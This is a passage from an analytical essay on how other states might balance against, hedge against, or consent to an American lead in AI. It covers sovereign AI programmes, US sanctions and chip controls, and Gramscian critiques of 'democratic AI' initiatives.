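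These thresholds are rough at best, as Fiammenghi admits of the lower one. Levy and Thompson also found that leading sea powers seldom provoked coalitions, unlike land powers, and the United States is more like Britain in this respect than like Napoleon's France. Nuclear weapons are a further complication, since Russia could destroy the United States despite accounting for only a small share of the world's military spending.

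The idea is still useful for thinking about AI. The United States became dominant in 1991 because the Soviet Union collapsed, so it did not rise slowly through the dangerous range in which rivals can still resist. A country building a decisive AI lead would probably pass through that range in full view of its rivals. If it did become dominant, the lack of resistance would not show whether others found its rule benign.

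### Hedging

Weaker states can also hedge, which means keeping good relations with a strong state while building alternatives in case it becomes dangerous or unreliable. Unlike soft balancing, hedging does not involve trying to frustrate the strong state's policies.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a government is changing suppliers to depend less on the strong state, because the alternative may simply be cheaper. The best sign is that the government pays more, or accepts a worse product, for something that would keep working if the strong state cut off supply. Timing also helps, since a government that starts looking for alternatives after a threat or a sanction probably has different reasons from one that starts after a price rise.

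European defence policy in 2025 combined continued reliance on the United States with an apparent effort to reduce it. In May the EU created a €150 billion programme of defence loans, and generally required that no more than 35 percent of the cost of a weapon's components come from outside the EU, Ukraine and a few associated countries. That summer European governments also began paying for American weapons to send to Ukraine. Russia was the main reason for rearming, and the rule on components also protects European jobs, but the rule makes little military sense unless the EU wanted to depend less on Washington.

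Hedging does not require much distrust. Suppose that losing access to American AI for a year would cost a country $50 billion, and that keeping a domestic alternative ready costs an extra $2 billion a year. The alternative is worth having if the chance of a cut-off in any year is above 2/50, or 4 percent. A government could be 95 percent confident of keeping access in any given year and still decide to pay. Hedging therefore shows only that a government thinks the risk is worth insuring against.

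### Would an AI lead provoke more resistance?

Some critics of the AI plans use this literature to argue that an American push for AI dominance would provoke the opposition that primacy mostly did not. They expect other states to resist more as the lead grows, and they also doubt that the lead would make the United States a hegemon. At the height of its power in the 1990s, the United States could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. Leading the whole system also takes economic weight, institutions that others accept and allies who see a benefit in it, and better AI does not automatically supply any of these. If those ties weakened, the critics fear, military threats might be the only way left to use an AI lead to set rules for everyone.

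Walt's theory gives some support to the first part. Distance did much to make American power tolerable, but it offers no protection against a cyberattack. AI that could find hidden missiles would also count as an offensive capability. Other major powers would then lose two of the things that had kept them calm, distance and a secure nuclear deterrent, even if American intentions had not changed.

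Some of these critics also appeal to power transition theory, according to which war becomes likely when a rising state catches up with the leader. The theory helps their case less than they suppose, because its supporters generally think that a wide gap keeps the peace. It would therefore favour a large, secure American lead over a narrow one.

The claim that an AI lead would not bring hegemony is convincing for a lead of a year or two, like the one Anthropic proposed in 2026. It is less convincing for a decisive strategic advantage, which would let a state dominate others without their agreement. Few governments would consider such dominance benign, though Gramscian writers would not call it hegemony, because they think hegemony requires consent.

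Coalitions may also work less well against AI than against armies. Allied armies can fight side by side, but countries cannot combine several older AI models into one as good as the newest. They would have to pool chips, money and researchers early enough to train a better model, or else try to slow the leader down. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) presents a qualitative model of this competition, in which each country tries to expand its own supply of chips, electricity, water and skilled workers and to damage its rival's. The paper cites Iran's use of drones against data centres as an example of a direct attack. The model covers possible actions and does not predict which ones states will take, but it suggests that resistance to an AI leader might skip the diplomatic stage that Pape and Paul described.

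### Sovereign AI and Chinese models

Clancy and Naugle define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a country independently controls its AI technologies. They compare it to air power, where a country that buys foreign jets depends on the seller as long as it flies them. They list economic gain, competitive advantage and national power as reasons to want it. Any of these could lead a government to build its own AI even if it trusted the United States completely.

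Many governments have started national AI programmes. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. South Korea chose five teams that August to build national models, and Switzerland released a fully open model, Apertus, in September. Officials usually cite reasons such as jobs, local languages and keeping up with the industry, and there is no need to doubt these reasons.

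Most of these programmes also run on American hardware. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said in August 2025 that it expected more than $20 billion from sovereign AI that year, over twice as much as the year before. In October, South Korea arranged to acquire over 260,000 Nvidia chips. A national model would help if an American company withdrew its service, but not for long if Washington cut off the supply of chips. A country that seriously expected American hostility would want to replace the chips too, and hardly any country besides China is trying to do so on a large scale.

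A few European decisions do look like distrust. After the United States sanctioned its officials, the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package, *Handelsblatt* reported in October 2025. The court had no commercial reason to switch then. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is a more typical case. In April 2024, before Trump returned to office, it decided to drop Microsoft's office software, both to save on licence fees and to control its own data.

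Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have also spread widely. In November 2025, researchers at MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face found that Chinese developers had overtaken American ones in downloads of new open models over the previous year, with about 17 percent of the total against 16 percent. The same month, Singapore's national AI programme based the newest version of its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen. Earlier versions had used models from Meta and Google.

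Price, quality and availability explain most of the use of Chinese models. A Microsoft report of January 2026 estimated that the Chinese company DeepSeek had about half the market in Cuba and Belarus and over 40 percent in Russia, where American services are restricted or missing. It also found that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions, and cited the absence of fees as a main reason. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek but had no obvious motive to exaggerate its success. Using a Chinese model also does not mean siding with China. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025.

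Nobody in Washington can switch off a model that a foreign company has already downloaded. Users who chose the model because it was free have unintentionally gained some protection against losing access, and this will weaken the leverage of any coalition that hopes to trade access to AI for political support.

### What the polls show

Opinion surveys measure distrust more directly, although they record what the public thinks rather than what governments do. In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 24 countries outside the United States whether they had confidence in President Trump to do the right thing in world affairs, and a median of 34 percent said they did. When Pew asked people to name their country's greatest threat, 68 percent of Mexicans and 59 percent of Canadians named the United States. Yet more than half of Canadians also named it as their country's most important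 ally, and a government that holds both views has reason to hedge.

The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, polled people in 21 countries in November 2025. In the EU countries it surveyed, respondents most often described the United States as a necessary partner. Only 16 percent saw it as an ally, and 20 percent saw it as a rival or an adversary.

Such figures depend heavily on who is president. Pew found that German confidence in the American president fell from 86 percent under Obama in 2016 to 11 percent under Trump in 2017, then rose from 10 percent to 78 percent when Biden took over. Defenders can fairly say that people abroad distrust Trump more than the United States, but swings that large suggest that foreign publics see little in the American system that would keep a president's policies steady.

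Pew asked people in 25 countries, including the United States, whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 37 percent trusted the United States and 27 percent trusted China, which supports the view that a democratic leader starts with an advantage. But 55 percent trusted their own country, and 53 percent trusted the European Union. People may have trusted the EU more because it has stricter AI laws than either power. The EU is also well behind both in AI, which makes it much less able to dominate anyone with it.

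## How has the United States used its control of networks and chips?

The United States has never had a decisive lead in AI, but for decades it has controlled other technologies that the rest of the world relies on. Banks everywhere need dollars, much of the internet runs through American companies, and the best AI chips are American designs. Washington's use of that control is probably the closest evidence of how it would use an AI lead. Unlike the record of its wars, this record includes many cases that hurt allies.

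### Why networks concentrate

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argued that globalisation had concentrated power, although many liberal scholars had expected it to spread power by making every country depend on every other. A new member of a network usually connects to whoever has the most connections. In the simplest model of this process, a bank with 30 links is ten times as likely to gain the next one as a bank with three. Early leads therefore grow until a few hubs handle most of the traffic. A member that dislikes a hub can't easily leave, because it would have to persuade many others to leave too.

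Banks use SWIFT to send each other payment instructions. In the 1970s, European banks and some American ones feared becoming dependent on a messaging system owned by First National City Bank of New York, the future Citibank, so they founded SWIFT as a cooperative with headquarters near Brussels. It served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The founders did not intend it, but they had built a network that the American government could use.

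A state with legal or physical control of a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Watching requires domestic agencies that can legally demand records and know how to analyse them, while shutting others out requires domestic regulators who can order companies to refuse customers and punish companies that disobey.

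In 2019 the United States had both kinds of institution for finance, but only the first kind for the internet. Several presidents had also thought that an open internet served American interests and helped spread democracy, so they mostly left technology companies alone. In 2016 the US government gave up its formal authority over ICANN, the body that manages internet domain names. This is an example of a dominant state giving up control of a central point, although foreign anger about American spying helped bring it about.

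### Watching allies

SWIFT refused to give its records to an international anti-money-laundering body in 1992. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records, and SWIFT found it hard to resist because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia. The Treasury then secretly used the records for years to trace terrorist money. When the programme became public, European politicians protested, but Farrell and Newman report that the dominant coalition in EU politics quietly approved, as long as the Americans shared what they found.

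In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), released documents showing how much further American surveillance went. Under the PRISM programme, the government could compel American technology companies to hand over foreigners' records. The NSA also copied data in bulk from undersea cables and internet exchanges. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, called this "a home game for us" because so much of the world's traffic crossed American territory.

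Some of the targets were friendly heads of government. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone since 2002, and PBS's *World Leaders Demand No-Spying Agreement with U.S* (2013) reported that at least 35 leaders had been monitored. President Obama told Merkel that he had not known. Intelligence officials disputed the White House's account in the Los Angeles Times' *White House OKd spying on allies, U.S. intelligence officials say* (2013), saying that the White House and the State Department had approved such operations. They spoke anonymously and were angry at being blamed, so their account may be self-serving. But Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that nobody had told her committee about certain surveillance for more than a decade, even though Congress had created it in the 1970s to stay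 informed about such activities.

The European Parliament's *US NSA surveillance programme, surveillance bodies in various Member States* (2014) records a 544 to 78 vote for a resolution that described transatlantic trust as profoundly shaken and called for a European strategy for greater independence in information technology. Parliament also criticised Britain's mass surveillance and told France, Germany and others to check their own laws. Europeans were partners in some of the surveillance as well as targets. When a Spanish newspaper reported that the NSA had gathered data on 60 million Spanish calls in a month, the agency's director replied that European services had collected such records and shared them.

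The United States stopped some of the operations, and Obama issued a directive meant to reassure foreigners, but the legal reforms mainly protected Americans. Merkel and the French president, François Hollande, demanded a mutual no-spying agreement with the United States but never got one.

Nobody has shown that the spying did Germany much material harm, and American intelligence probably helped protect Germans from terrorism. But the spying shows that an ally's leader could not count on privacy when her calls were easy to reach. An American AI company can receive far more than phone calls, because its customers type in business plans, software and sometimes drafts of government policy.

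### Iran and the European companies

In 2012 American campaigners and senators pressed for SWIFT to expel Iranian banks, and the EU, which had its own fears about Iran's nuclear programme, banned SWIFT from serving them. Iran made relief from these measures a central demand in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement, in which it accepted limits on its programme. This is the most favourable example for defenders of American network power, because the two main jurisdictions agreed, the aim was to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and a settlement followed.

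President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018, although Iran was complying with it, and reimposed sanctions. Many of these were secondary sanctions, which punish foreign companies for dealing with the target even if those companies have no presence in the United States. A European manufacturer that kept selling to Iran risked losing access to American customers, and its bank risked losing access to dollars.

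Britain, France and Germany wanted to save the agreement. The EU updated a law that forbids European companies to obey such sanctions, but the Jacques Delors Institute's *EU and US sanctions* (2018) notes that nobody had ever applied the prohibition. The companies left anyway. RealClearWorld's *Europe’s Leading Companies Are Bowing to U.S. Sanctions* (2018) names Airbus, Maersk, Peugeot, Total and Siemens among them. According to Clingendael's *European performance*, the withdrawal cost European business at least €38 billion, including about €33 billion for French business. Much of that was business that companies had expected but never did, so the figure is only a rough indication of the scale.

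Public bodies also gave way. The European Investment Bank, which the EU's member states own, could not defy Washington because it raises money on American markets. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks over the EU's protests. Banks became reluctant to process even payments that the sanctions did not cover, according to Erästö (2020) in *European Non-Proliferation Diplomacy in the Shadow of Secondary Sanctions*. A study for the European Parliament (2020) found the EU especially exposed to such measures and questioned whether they were legal.

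The three governments then set up INSTEX, a channel for trading with Iran without dollars. It handled one transaction, a shipment of medical goods in 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint statement by Germany, France and the United Kingdom (E3) on INSTEX* (2023) says they closed it because Iran had blocked every other deal. Clingendael stresses that INSTEX took more than a year to start working and that the Europeans had narrowed it to humanitarian goods. The two explanations are compatible, since Iran had little reason to help a channel that could not handle payments for its oil.

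The three governments and the EU had promised Iran trade in return for nuclear limits, but they could not keep that promise once Washington reversed its policy. Members of an American-led AI coalition would be in the same position if they promised a third country AI services that ran on American models or chips.

### Chip controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to send China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It also claimed authority over many chips made abroad with American technology, so factories in Taiwan had to obey. The department said it aimed to keep China from using the chips for advanced weapons and human rights abuses. But three weeks earlier President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that in such technologies the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

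Limiting military use and preserving a lead can require different policies. A rule meant only to limit military use could allow sales to a Chinese hospital, while a rule meant to preserve a lead would try to stop them. Chhabra (2025) combined the two aims in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his Senate testimony on behalf of Anthropic. He called access to chips the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap, and he said that Chinese policy deliberately passes commercial AI advances to the armed forces. If he is right about that policy, nobody can cleanly separate civilian buyers from the army, and even a rule meant only to limit military use may have to restrict civilian sales.

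The controls have spread to many other countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes how the department extended them in October 2023 to cover all 22 countries under an American arms embargo, as well as companies anywhere with their headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those countries. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) says the rule expanded controls on chips and on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The rule exempted 18 close partners from most limits and capped sales to most other countries, including Poland, a NATO ally. The Trump administration began to rescind it in May, two days before companies had to comply.

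The new administration's policy changed direction several times. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. In December Chhabra urged senators to resist exports of the much stronger H200. Six days later Trump announced that he would allow them in exchange for a 25 percent share. Neither payment would reduce any security risk from China having the chips. The rule that followed, in the Federal Register (2026), capped shipments of each product to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States and required buyers to screen their remote users.

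Washington has also traded controls for concessions. In September 2025 it extended its blacklists to any company at least half owned by listed parties, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% “Affiliates Rule”* (2025) explains. China responded in October with worldwide export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* describes the resulting deal, in which each side suspended its new measure. States often trade security measures this way, and arms control depends on it. But a third country that had adjusted its business to the American rule would have learned that a deal with Beijing could suspend it.

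The older rules remained in force despite the reversals. In May 2026 the department reminded exporters that they still needed licences to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

The rule of November 2026 extended American controls further into other countries. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in foreign data centres, which the earlier controls on shipments did not clearly prevent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Citing the risk of smuggling, the department also imposed a general licence requirement on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but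 exempted qualifying buyers that have their headquarters or a parent company in the United States.

An Indonesian company that wants to build a data centre in Jakarta therefore needs Washington's permission for its chips, while for an American competitor there, a report may be enough. The distinction has a security rationale, because American officials can inspect and punish an American company more easily. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage in five foreign markets, and Indonesians have no obvious way to tell whether security or commercial advantage mattered more.

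The rule's authorship was also odd. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen before. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also led trade talks with China, so other governments may reasonably wonder whether the United States will bargain with this control too.

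### Access that cannot be stored

Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) point out in *The AI Divide* that nobody can stockpile the use of a model that runs in someone else's data centre. A country can store oil before an embargo, and its chips keep working after sales stop, but each request to such a model needs a live connection to equipment that a few American companies control. The US government can order those companies to stop serving a country. Running the model in a national data centre helps only partly, because the model soon falls behind without updates from its developer.

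Winter-Levy and Leicht concede that a cut-off would have done limited damage in early 2026, because few hospitals, power grids or armed forces depended on frontier models, but they expect the damage to grow as dependence does. As an example of American behaviour, they cite a technology deal with Britain that Washington reportedly suspended in December 2025 in a dispute over British food safety standards. Britain did not lose access to any model, so this pressure over future cooperation was much milder than a cut-off. But the dispute had nothing to do with AI security, and Britain is one of the United States' closest allies.

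AI models are easier to replace than SWIFT, which should reassure customers. A bank has to use the messaging service that other banks use, but a company can often switch models in days, and it can keep a downloaded model for good. The threat of a cut-off is therefore only as strong as the gap between the best model and the next best one available, which a lead-then-share strategy is meant to make large.

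Private companies can also withdraw access on their own. In September 2025 Anthropic denied access to companies anywhere in the world with majority owners based in China or other restricted places. Chhabra presented the ban as part of a duty to put American national security first. A supplier can also gain from its position without cutting anyone off. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* warns dependent states about selective withholding, in which the supplier keeps its newest capabilities to itself while still selling older ones.

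### Mythos and the broken codes

Two events in 2026 tested selective access. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company decided not to release it generally. It gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them. The partners it named at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, were all headquartered in the United States. About 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Outside the United States, the clearest case of early access was the British government's AI Security Institute, which tested the model that month.

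In late November Anthropic published four papers of AI results on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had also found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, which they reported to the US government instead of publishing. American officials then urged organisations to replace their older codes faster. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies announced no pause but said that they had restricted access to the findings and that the public faced no immediate threat. Britain's cybersecurity agency publicly confirmed the discoveries, so at least one ally knew something about them.

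This can be read charitably as responsible containment. Security researchers routinely report a flaw to those who can repair it before making it public, and leaks are less likely when fewer people know. Apple's and Microsoft's repairs also protect their customers in Jakarta and São Paulo. In the case of the codes, officials publicly advised switching faster. That is evidence against a plan to exploit the weaknesses, because a government that wanted to read foreign messages for as long as possible would have kept quiet.

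The suspicious reading starts from the NSA's two jobs, protecting American communications and breaking into foreign ones. The documents Snowden released described an NSA programme for getting around online encryption. An agency that learns of a weakness first can exploit it while others are still replacing their software, and can also use it on messages it has already stored. Mythos raised a similar worry, because a tool for finding flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, and most governments could not check how its holders used it.

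So far, the public evidence fits containment somewhat better, but it cannot rule out private advantage, because secrecy would serve either aim. The best evidence would be how soon the companies or Washington give foreign governments and software makers enough detail to protect themselves. Even if the aim was containment, an American company and the American government chose who would be protected first. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who favours careful disclosure, has argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a long delay in sharing those details would be dangerous for everyone.

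### Who decides how American AI is used?

The companies and the government do not always agree. Anthropic had supplied Claude to the American military under a contract that barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, and to label the company a "supply chain risk", a term normally reserved for suppliers under foreign influence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the limits in a public statement on 26 February 2026.

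The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would apply the label, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the label appears to be an attempt to punish the company and intimidate others, and notes that the military was then using Claude to support its operations in Iran. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

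The Pentagon had a serious argument that an elected government, rather than a contractor, should decide how its armed forces use a lawful tool. Anthropic could reply that a company may choose what it sells, and that its models were not yet reliable enough to select targets alone. The lawsuit also showed that American courts can restrain a president quickly when someone with standing sues.

People abroad had no such standing, and the dispute was hardly about them. Anthropic's limit on surveillance covered Americans, and Amodei's statement supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. Even if the company had won completely, its terms would still have allowed the kind of spying that angered Merkel. The ban on fully autonomous weapons would have protected foreigners, but Anthropic defended it mostly by arguing that current systems are not reliable enough, and their reliability could improve.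 Segal concludes that nobody has settled whether the firms or the state should govern AI, and he warns that politicising their relationship could make other countries distrust American technology.

### Military risk, willing allies and overuse

Defenders of this record can say that much of it concerned real dangers. Iran had hidden nuclear work, terrorists moved money through banks, and China's armed forces want AI. This is a good defence of the 2012 sanctions and the original chip controls. It does not apply to the cases of Merkel's phone or British food standards, and the 2018 sanctions wrecked an agreement that was limiting the danger they were supposed to address.

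Allies have also taken part willingly. The EU ordered SWIFT to expel Iranian banks in 2012. The Netherlands agreed to stop ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China, and the chip controls would be much less effective without Dutch and Japanese help. Farrell and Newman thought in 2019 that European states gained more than they lost from American control of networks, and they quoted a French parliamentary report that attributed Europe's tolerance to shared values and interests. But allies' consent is easy to observe only when they already agree with Washington. When they disagreed about Iran, their companies obeyed the American government rather than their own.

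Farrell and Newman also expected overuse of the hubs to be self-defeating, because other states would build ways around them. They cite the American decision to cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which seems to have made Beijing rethink its dependence on foreign chips. They also cite President Putin's remark in 2014 that the Americans were cutting the branch they sat on. In their view, losing European allies would be the most dangerous, because those allies could build real alternatives. This check on American power has worked slowly or not at all. INSTEX failed, and many governments' sovereign AI programmes still run mostly on American chips.

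China, a rival with a chokepoint of its own, has restrained Washington much faster. Its threat to withhold rare earths led Washington to suspend the ownership rule within weeks. Farrell observed of the wider 2025 trade truce, in *The Weaponized World Economy*, that the United States was discovering what it is like to be treated as it had treated others. But a decisive lead in AI might let the United States find substitutes for China's metals, as it might for ASML's machines.

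## Does talk of "democratic AI" win consent to American dominance?

Washington has seldom needed to cut a country off from American technology, because most countries use it willingly. Followers of Antonio Gramsci, who study that willingness, think a dominant power is most secure when others see its leadership as natural and in their own interest. They would see the phrase "democratic AI" as an attempt to win that acceptance.

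### What Gramsci meant by consent

Gramsci helped found the Italian Communist Party and did his main writing in a fascist prison between 1929 and 1935. He wanted to know why a revolution like Russia's could not simply be repeated in Western Europe. Part of his answer was that Western capitalists ruled mostly by consent. Churches, schools and newspapers taught people to regard the existing order as normal, and the ruling class made real concessions to workers without giving up its own position. He borrowed Machiavelli's image of power as a centaur, half man and half beast, to describe how a secure ruling class combines consent with force that is always available but rarely used.

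Gramsci argued that a group that comes to lead others first recognises its own narrow interests, then those of its whole class, and finally presents its interests as everyone's. The last step works only if the other groups gain something, so he did not think their consent was simply a fraud. Evidence that America's partners benefit therefore does not refute him. He would ask whether the United States ever compromises its vital interests to provide those benefits.

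### How Cox and Gill applied it to world politics

Robert Cox, a Canadian scholar who had worked for the International Labour Organization, brought Gramsci's ideas into international relations in two articles published in 1981 and 1983. In the first, as Sinclair (2016) explains in *Robert W. Cox's Method of Historical Structures Redux*, he analysed any lasting order as a combination of material capabilities, ideas and institutions. Material capabilities include technology, factories and natural resources. Ideas include shared expectations, such as diplomatic immunity, and rival pictures of how the world should work. Institutions stabilise an order, though they can become a "battleground" for its opponents. In a hegemonic order, the three reinforce one another. The leader's wealth pays for institutions, the institutions spread its ideas, and the ideas make its wealth and influence look legitimate.

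Cox's 1983 article, republished in Spanish as *Gramsci, hegemonía y relaciones internacionales* (Cox, 2016), applied this to history. He argued that a state becomes hegemonic by founding an order that most other states find compatible with their interests, rather than by exploiting them directly. He thought Britain had done so from about 1845 to 1875 and the United States from 1945 to 1965. Free trade suited Britain, which had the most advanced industry, but economists taught it as true for every country.

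Gramsci used the term "historic bloc" for a combination of economic power, political institutions and ideas that a leading class holds together. Cox thought such a bloc could form only within a country, but Stephen Gill described one that crossed borders. In *American Hegemony and the Trilateral Commission* (1990), Gill studied a private body where politicians, executives and academics from North America, Western Europe and Japan developed a common outlook. In his account, the leading country's partners are foreign elites who share its interests, while other people in their countries may not.

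Cox also used Gramsci's term *trasformismo*, the absorption of possible opponents, which Italian politicians such as Giovanni Giolitti practised before the First World War. He compared hegemony to a pillow that absorbs blows until the attacker finds it comfortable. Cox thought international organisations absorbed talented people from poorer countries, who joined hoping to change the system and ended up working within it. He thought they absorbed ideas too. "Self-reliance" began as a demand for independent development, and international agencies turned it into support for do-it-yourself welfare programmes.

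Using Cox's scheme to interpret American AI strategy extends his work, and the conclusions below about particular companies are inferences that neither he nor Gill drew. Cox died in 2018, and most published work that applies Gramsci to AI concerns culture or national AI programmes. In *Gramsci's Nightmare*, Zuckerman (2025) argues that language models turn the historic bloc that produced them into code that even ideologically motivated billionaires find hard to change.

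### OpenAI for Countries

In a July 2024 newspaper article, which GZERO Media (2024) summarised, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described AI as a race between democratic and authoritarian visions. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme to spread "democratic AI". It gave examples of what this meant: people can choose how they work with AI and direct it, governments cannot use AI to amass control, and companies compete in a free market. It also said the best way to advance democratic AI was to partner closely with the American government.

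None of the three examples gives a foreign government or its citizens a vote on how OpenAI develops or supplies its models. The company said it was keen to explore "global democratic input" in future, but it set the terms it offered itself, in coordination with Washington. "Democratic" here describes the values the technology should respect.

Partner countries would get data centres on their own territory, a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and public services, and a start-up fund that combined local money with OpenAI's. In return they would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure project, and therefore in what OpenAI called "continued US-led AI leadership". Global expansion was one key to making the company's enormous investments pay off, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025). A Gramscian would see this as a very clear example of a private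 interest presented as a universal one, though most companies that sell something useful present their interests in the same way.

The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, and nationwide access to ChatGPT. The Emirates would also invest in Stargate in the United States. The newsletter Superintelligence reported that the country would match each dollar it spent on the Abu Dhabi site with a dollar for American AI infrastructure, and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate the site. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI vice president, hoped the deal would help bring as many countries as possible "onto the U.S. rails", according to Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025).

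Emirati elites are partners in this arrangement as well as customers. In *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), on Mohamed bin Zayed's website, the head of the Emirati company G42 called the company a "founding partner". The Abu Dhabi investment company MGX is one of the four partners in the American Stargate venture, as The Decoder notes in *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure*. This looks very much like the cross-border bloc that Gill described. MGX's investment also gives Abu Dhabi some influence, since OpenAI would find it hard to replace such a large investor.

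OpenAI nevertheless called the programme "rooted in democratic values". That phrase is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own example about governments amassing control, but the deal would not have surprised Cox. He thought that countries on the edge of a hegemonic order tend to import the leading country's economic model and some of its culture but keep their old power structures, and that they find its political model harder to adopt.

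In an undated policy on national security and police work, OpenAI concedes that some important American partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". It says strategic alignment alone should not settle such cases, and that it may suspend or end a partnership. It also bans mass domestic surveillance, and the ban could restrain a government like the UAE's if OpenAI enforced it. But the policy defines this as surveillance by a government of people within its own jurisdiction, so the ban would not stop American agencies from watching Emiratis abroad.

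### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Hine and Floridi (2025), in *Winning the AI Race?*, see it as continuing earlier American strategy for AI leadership. The administration proposed to export the whole American "stack" of chips, models, software, applications and standards to every country willing to join what it called America's AI alliance. An executive order issued the same day created the export programme. Groups of companies propose complete packages and name the countries they want to sell to, the Commerce Department chooses among the proposals, and the chosen groups can receive federal loans and guarantees.

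A buyer, which need not be a democracy, could get a working system on credit much sooner than it could build one. But the executive order gave foreign governments no part in choosing the packages or the standards that come with them. Chen (2026) argues in *The Big AI State* that Washington is opening markets for American-aligned infrastructure while taking ownership stakes in important companies, which makes its commercial and strategic aims harder to separate. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026) calls the government and the technology companies a ruling coalition whose relationship is close but full of conflict. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is an example of that conflict.

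The administration openly stated its goal, which Chen quotes as "unchallenged global technological dominance". Its plan also advised using tariffs and export rules against allies that sold China what American companies were barred from selling. Gramsci used the centaur, half animal and half human, as an image of power that combines coercion with consent. Coercion usually stays in the background, but the plan sets it out alongside the appeal for consent. By Cox's standard this is poor hegemonic practice, because other countries are supposed to recognise their own interests in the leader's programme. The administration offers them good products and warns them not to disobey, but gives little explanation of why American dominance would be good for them.

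### Anthropic's coalition of democracies

Anthropic's May 2026 argument is closer to what Gramsci had in mind, because in it Anthropic speaks for democracies in general. Anthropic argues that a commanding lead would attract partners, who would enlarge both the market for American AI and the coalition that sets global norms, and that the larger coalition would then strengthen the lead. In Cox's account, capabilities, ideas and institutions reinforce one another in much the same way, though Anthropic welcomes the result. Partners would gain trade and better protection against Chinese cyberattacks.

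Anthropic argued that the political system in which companies build the most advanced AI helps determine "whose security it protects, and whose interests it ultimately serves". In its good scenario, every leading laboratory is in the United States. By this reasoning, the technology would primarily serve American interests, and democracies such as Japan and India would have to hope that their interests matched America's. Anthropic did not say how the coalition would make decisions or what would happen if its members outvoted Washington.

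The scenario also leaves Chinese companies with no market share outside "a narrow group of autocracies". Since a large share of the world's governments are autocratic, many autocracies would presumably use American AI, as the UAE does, so "democratic" would describe the supplier but not many of its customers.

In its bad scenario, Anthropic warned that cheap Chinese data centres would give the Communist Party significant influence over the countries that used them. That fear is reasonable, but if Chinese infrastructure gives its supplier influence over the buyer, so does American infrastructure. Anthropic can reply that American voters and courts would restrain how Washington used that influence, though they have restrained Washington much less abroad than at home.

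### Selling sovereignty

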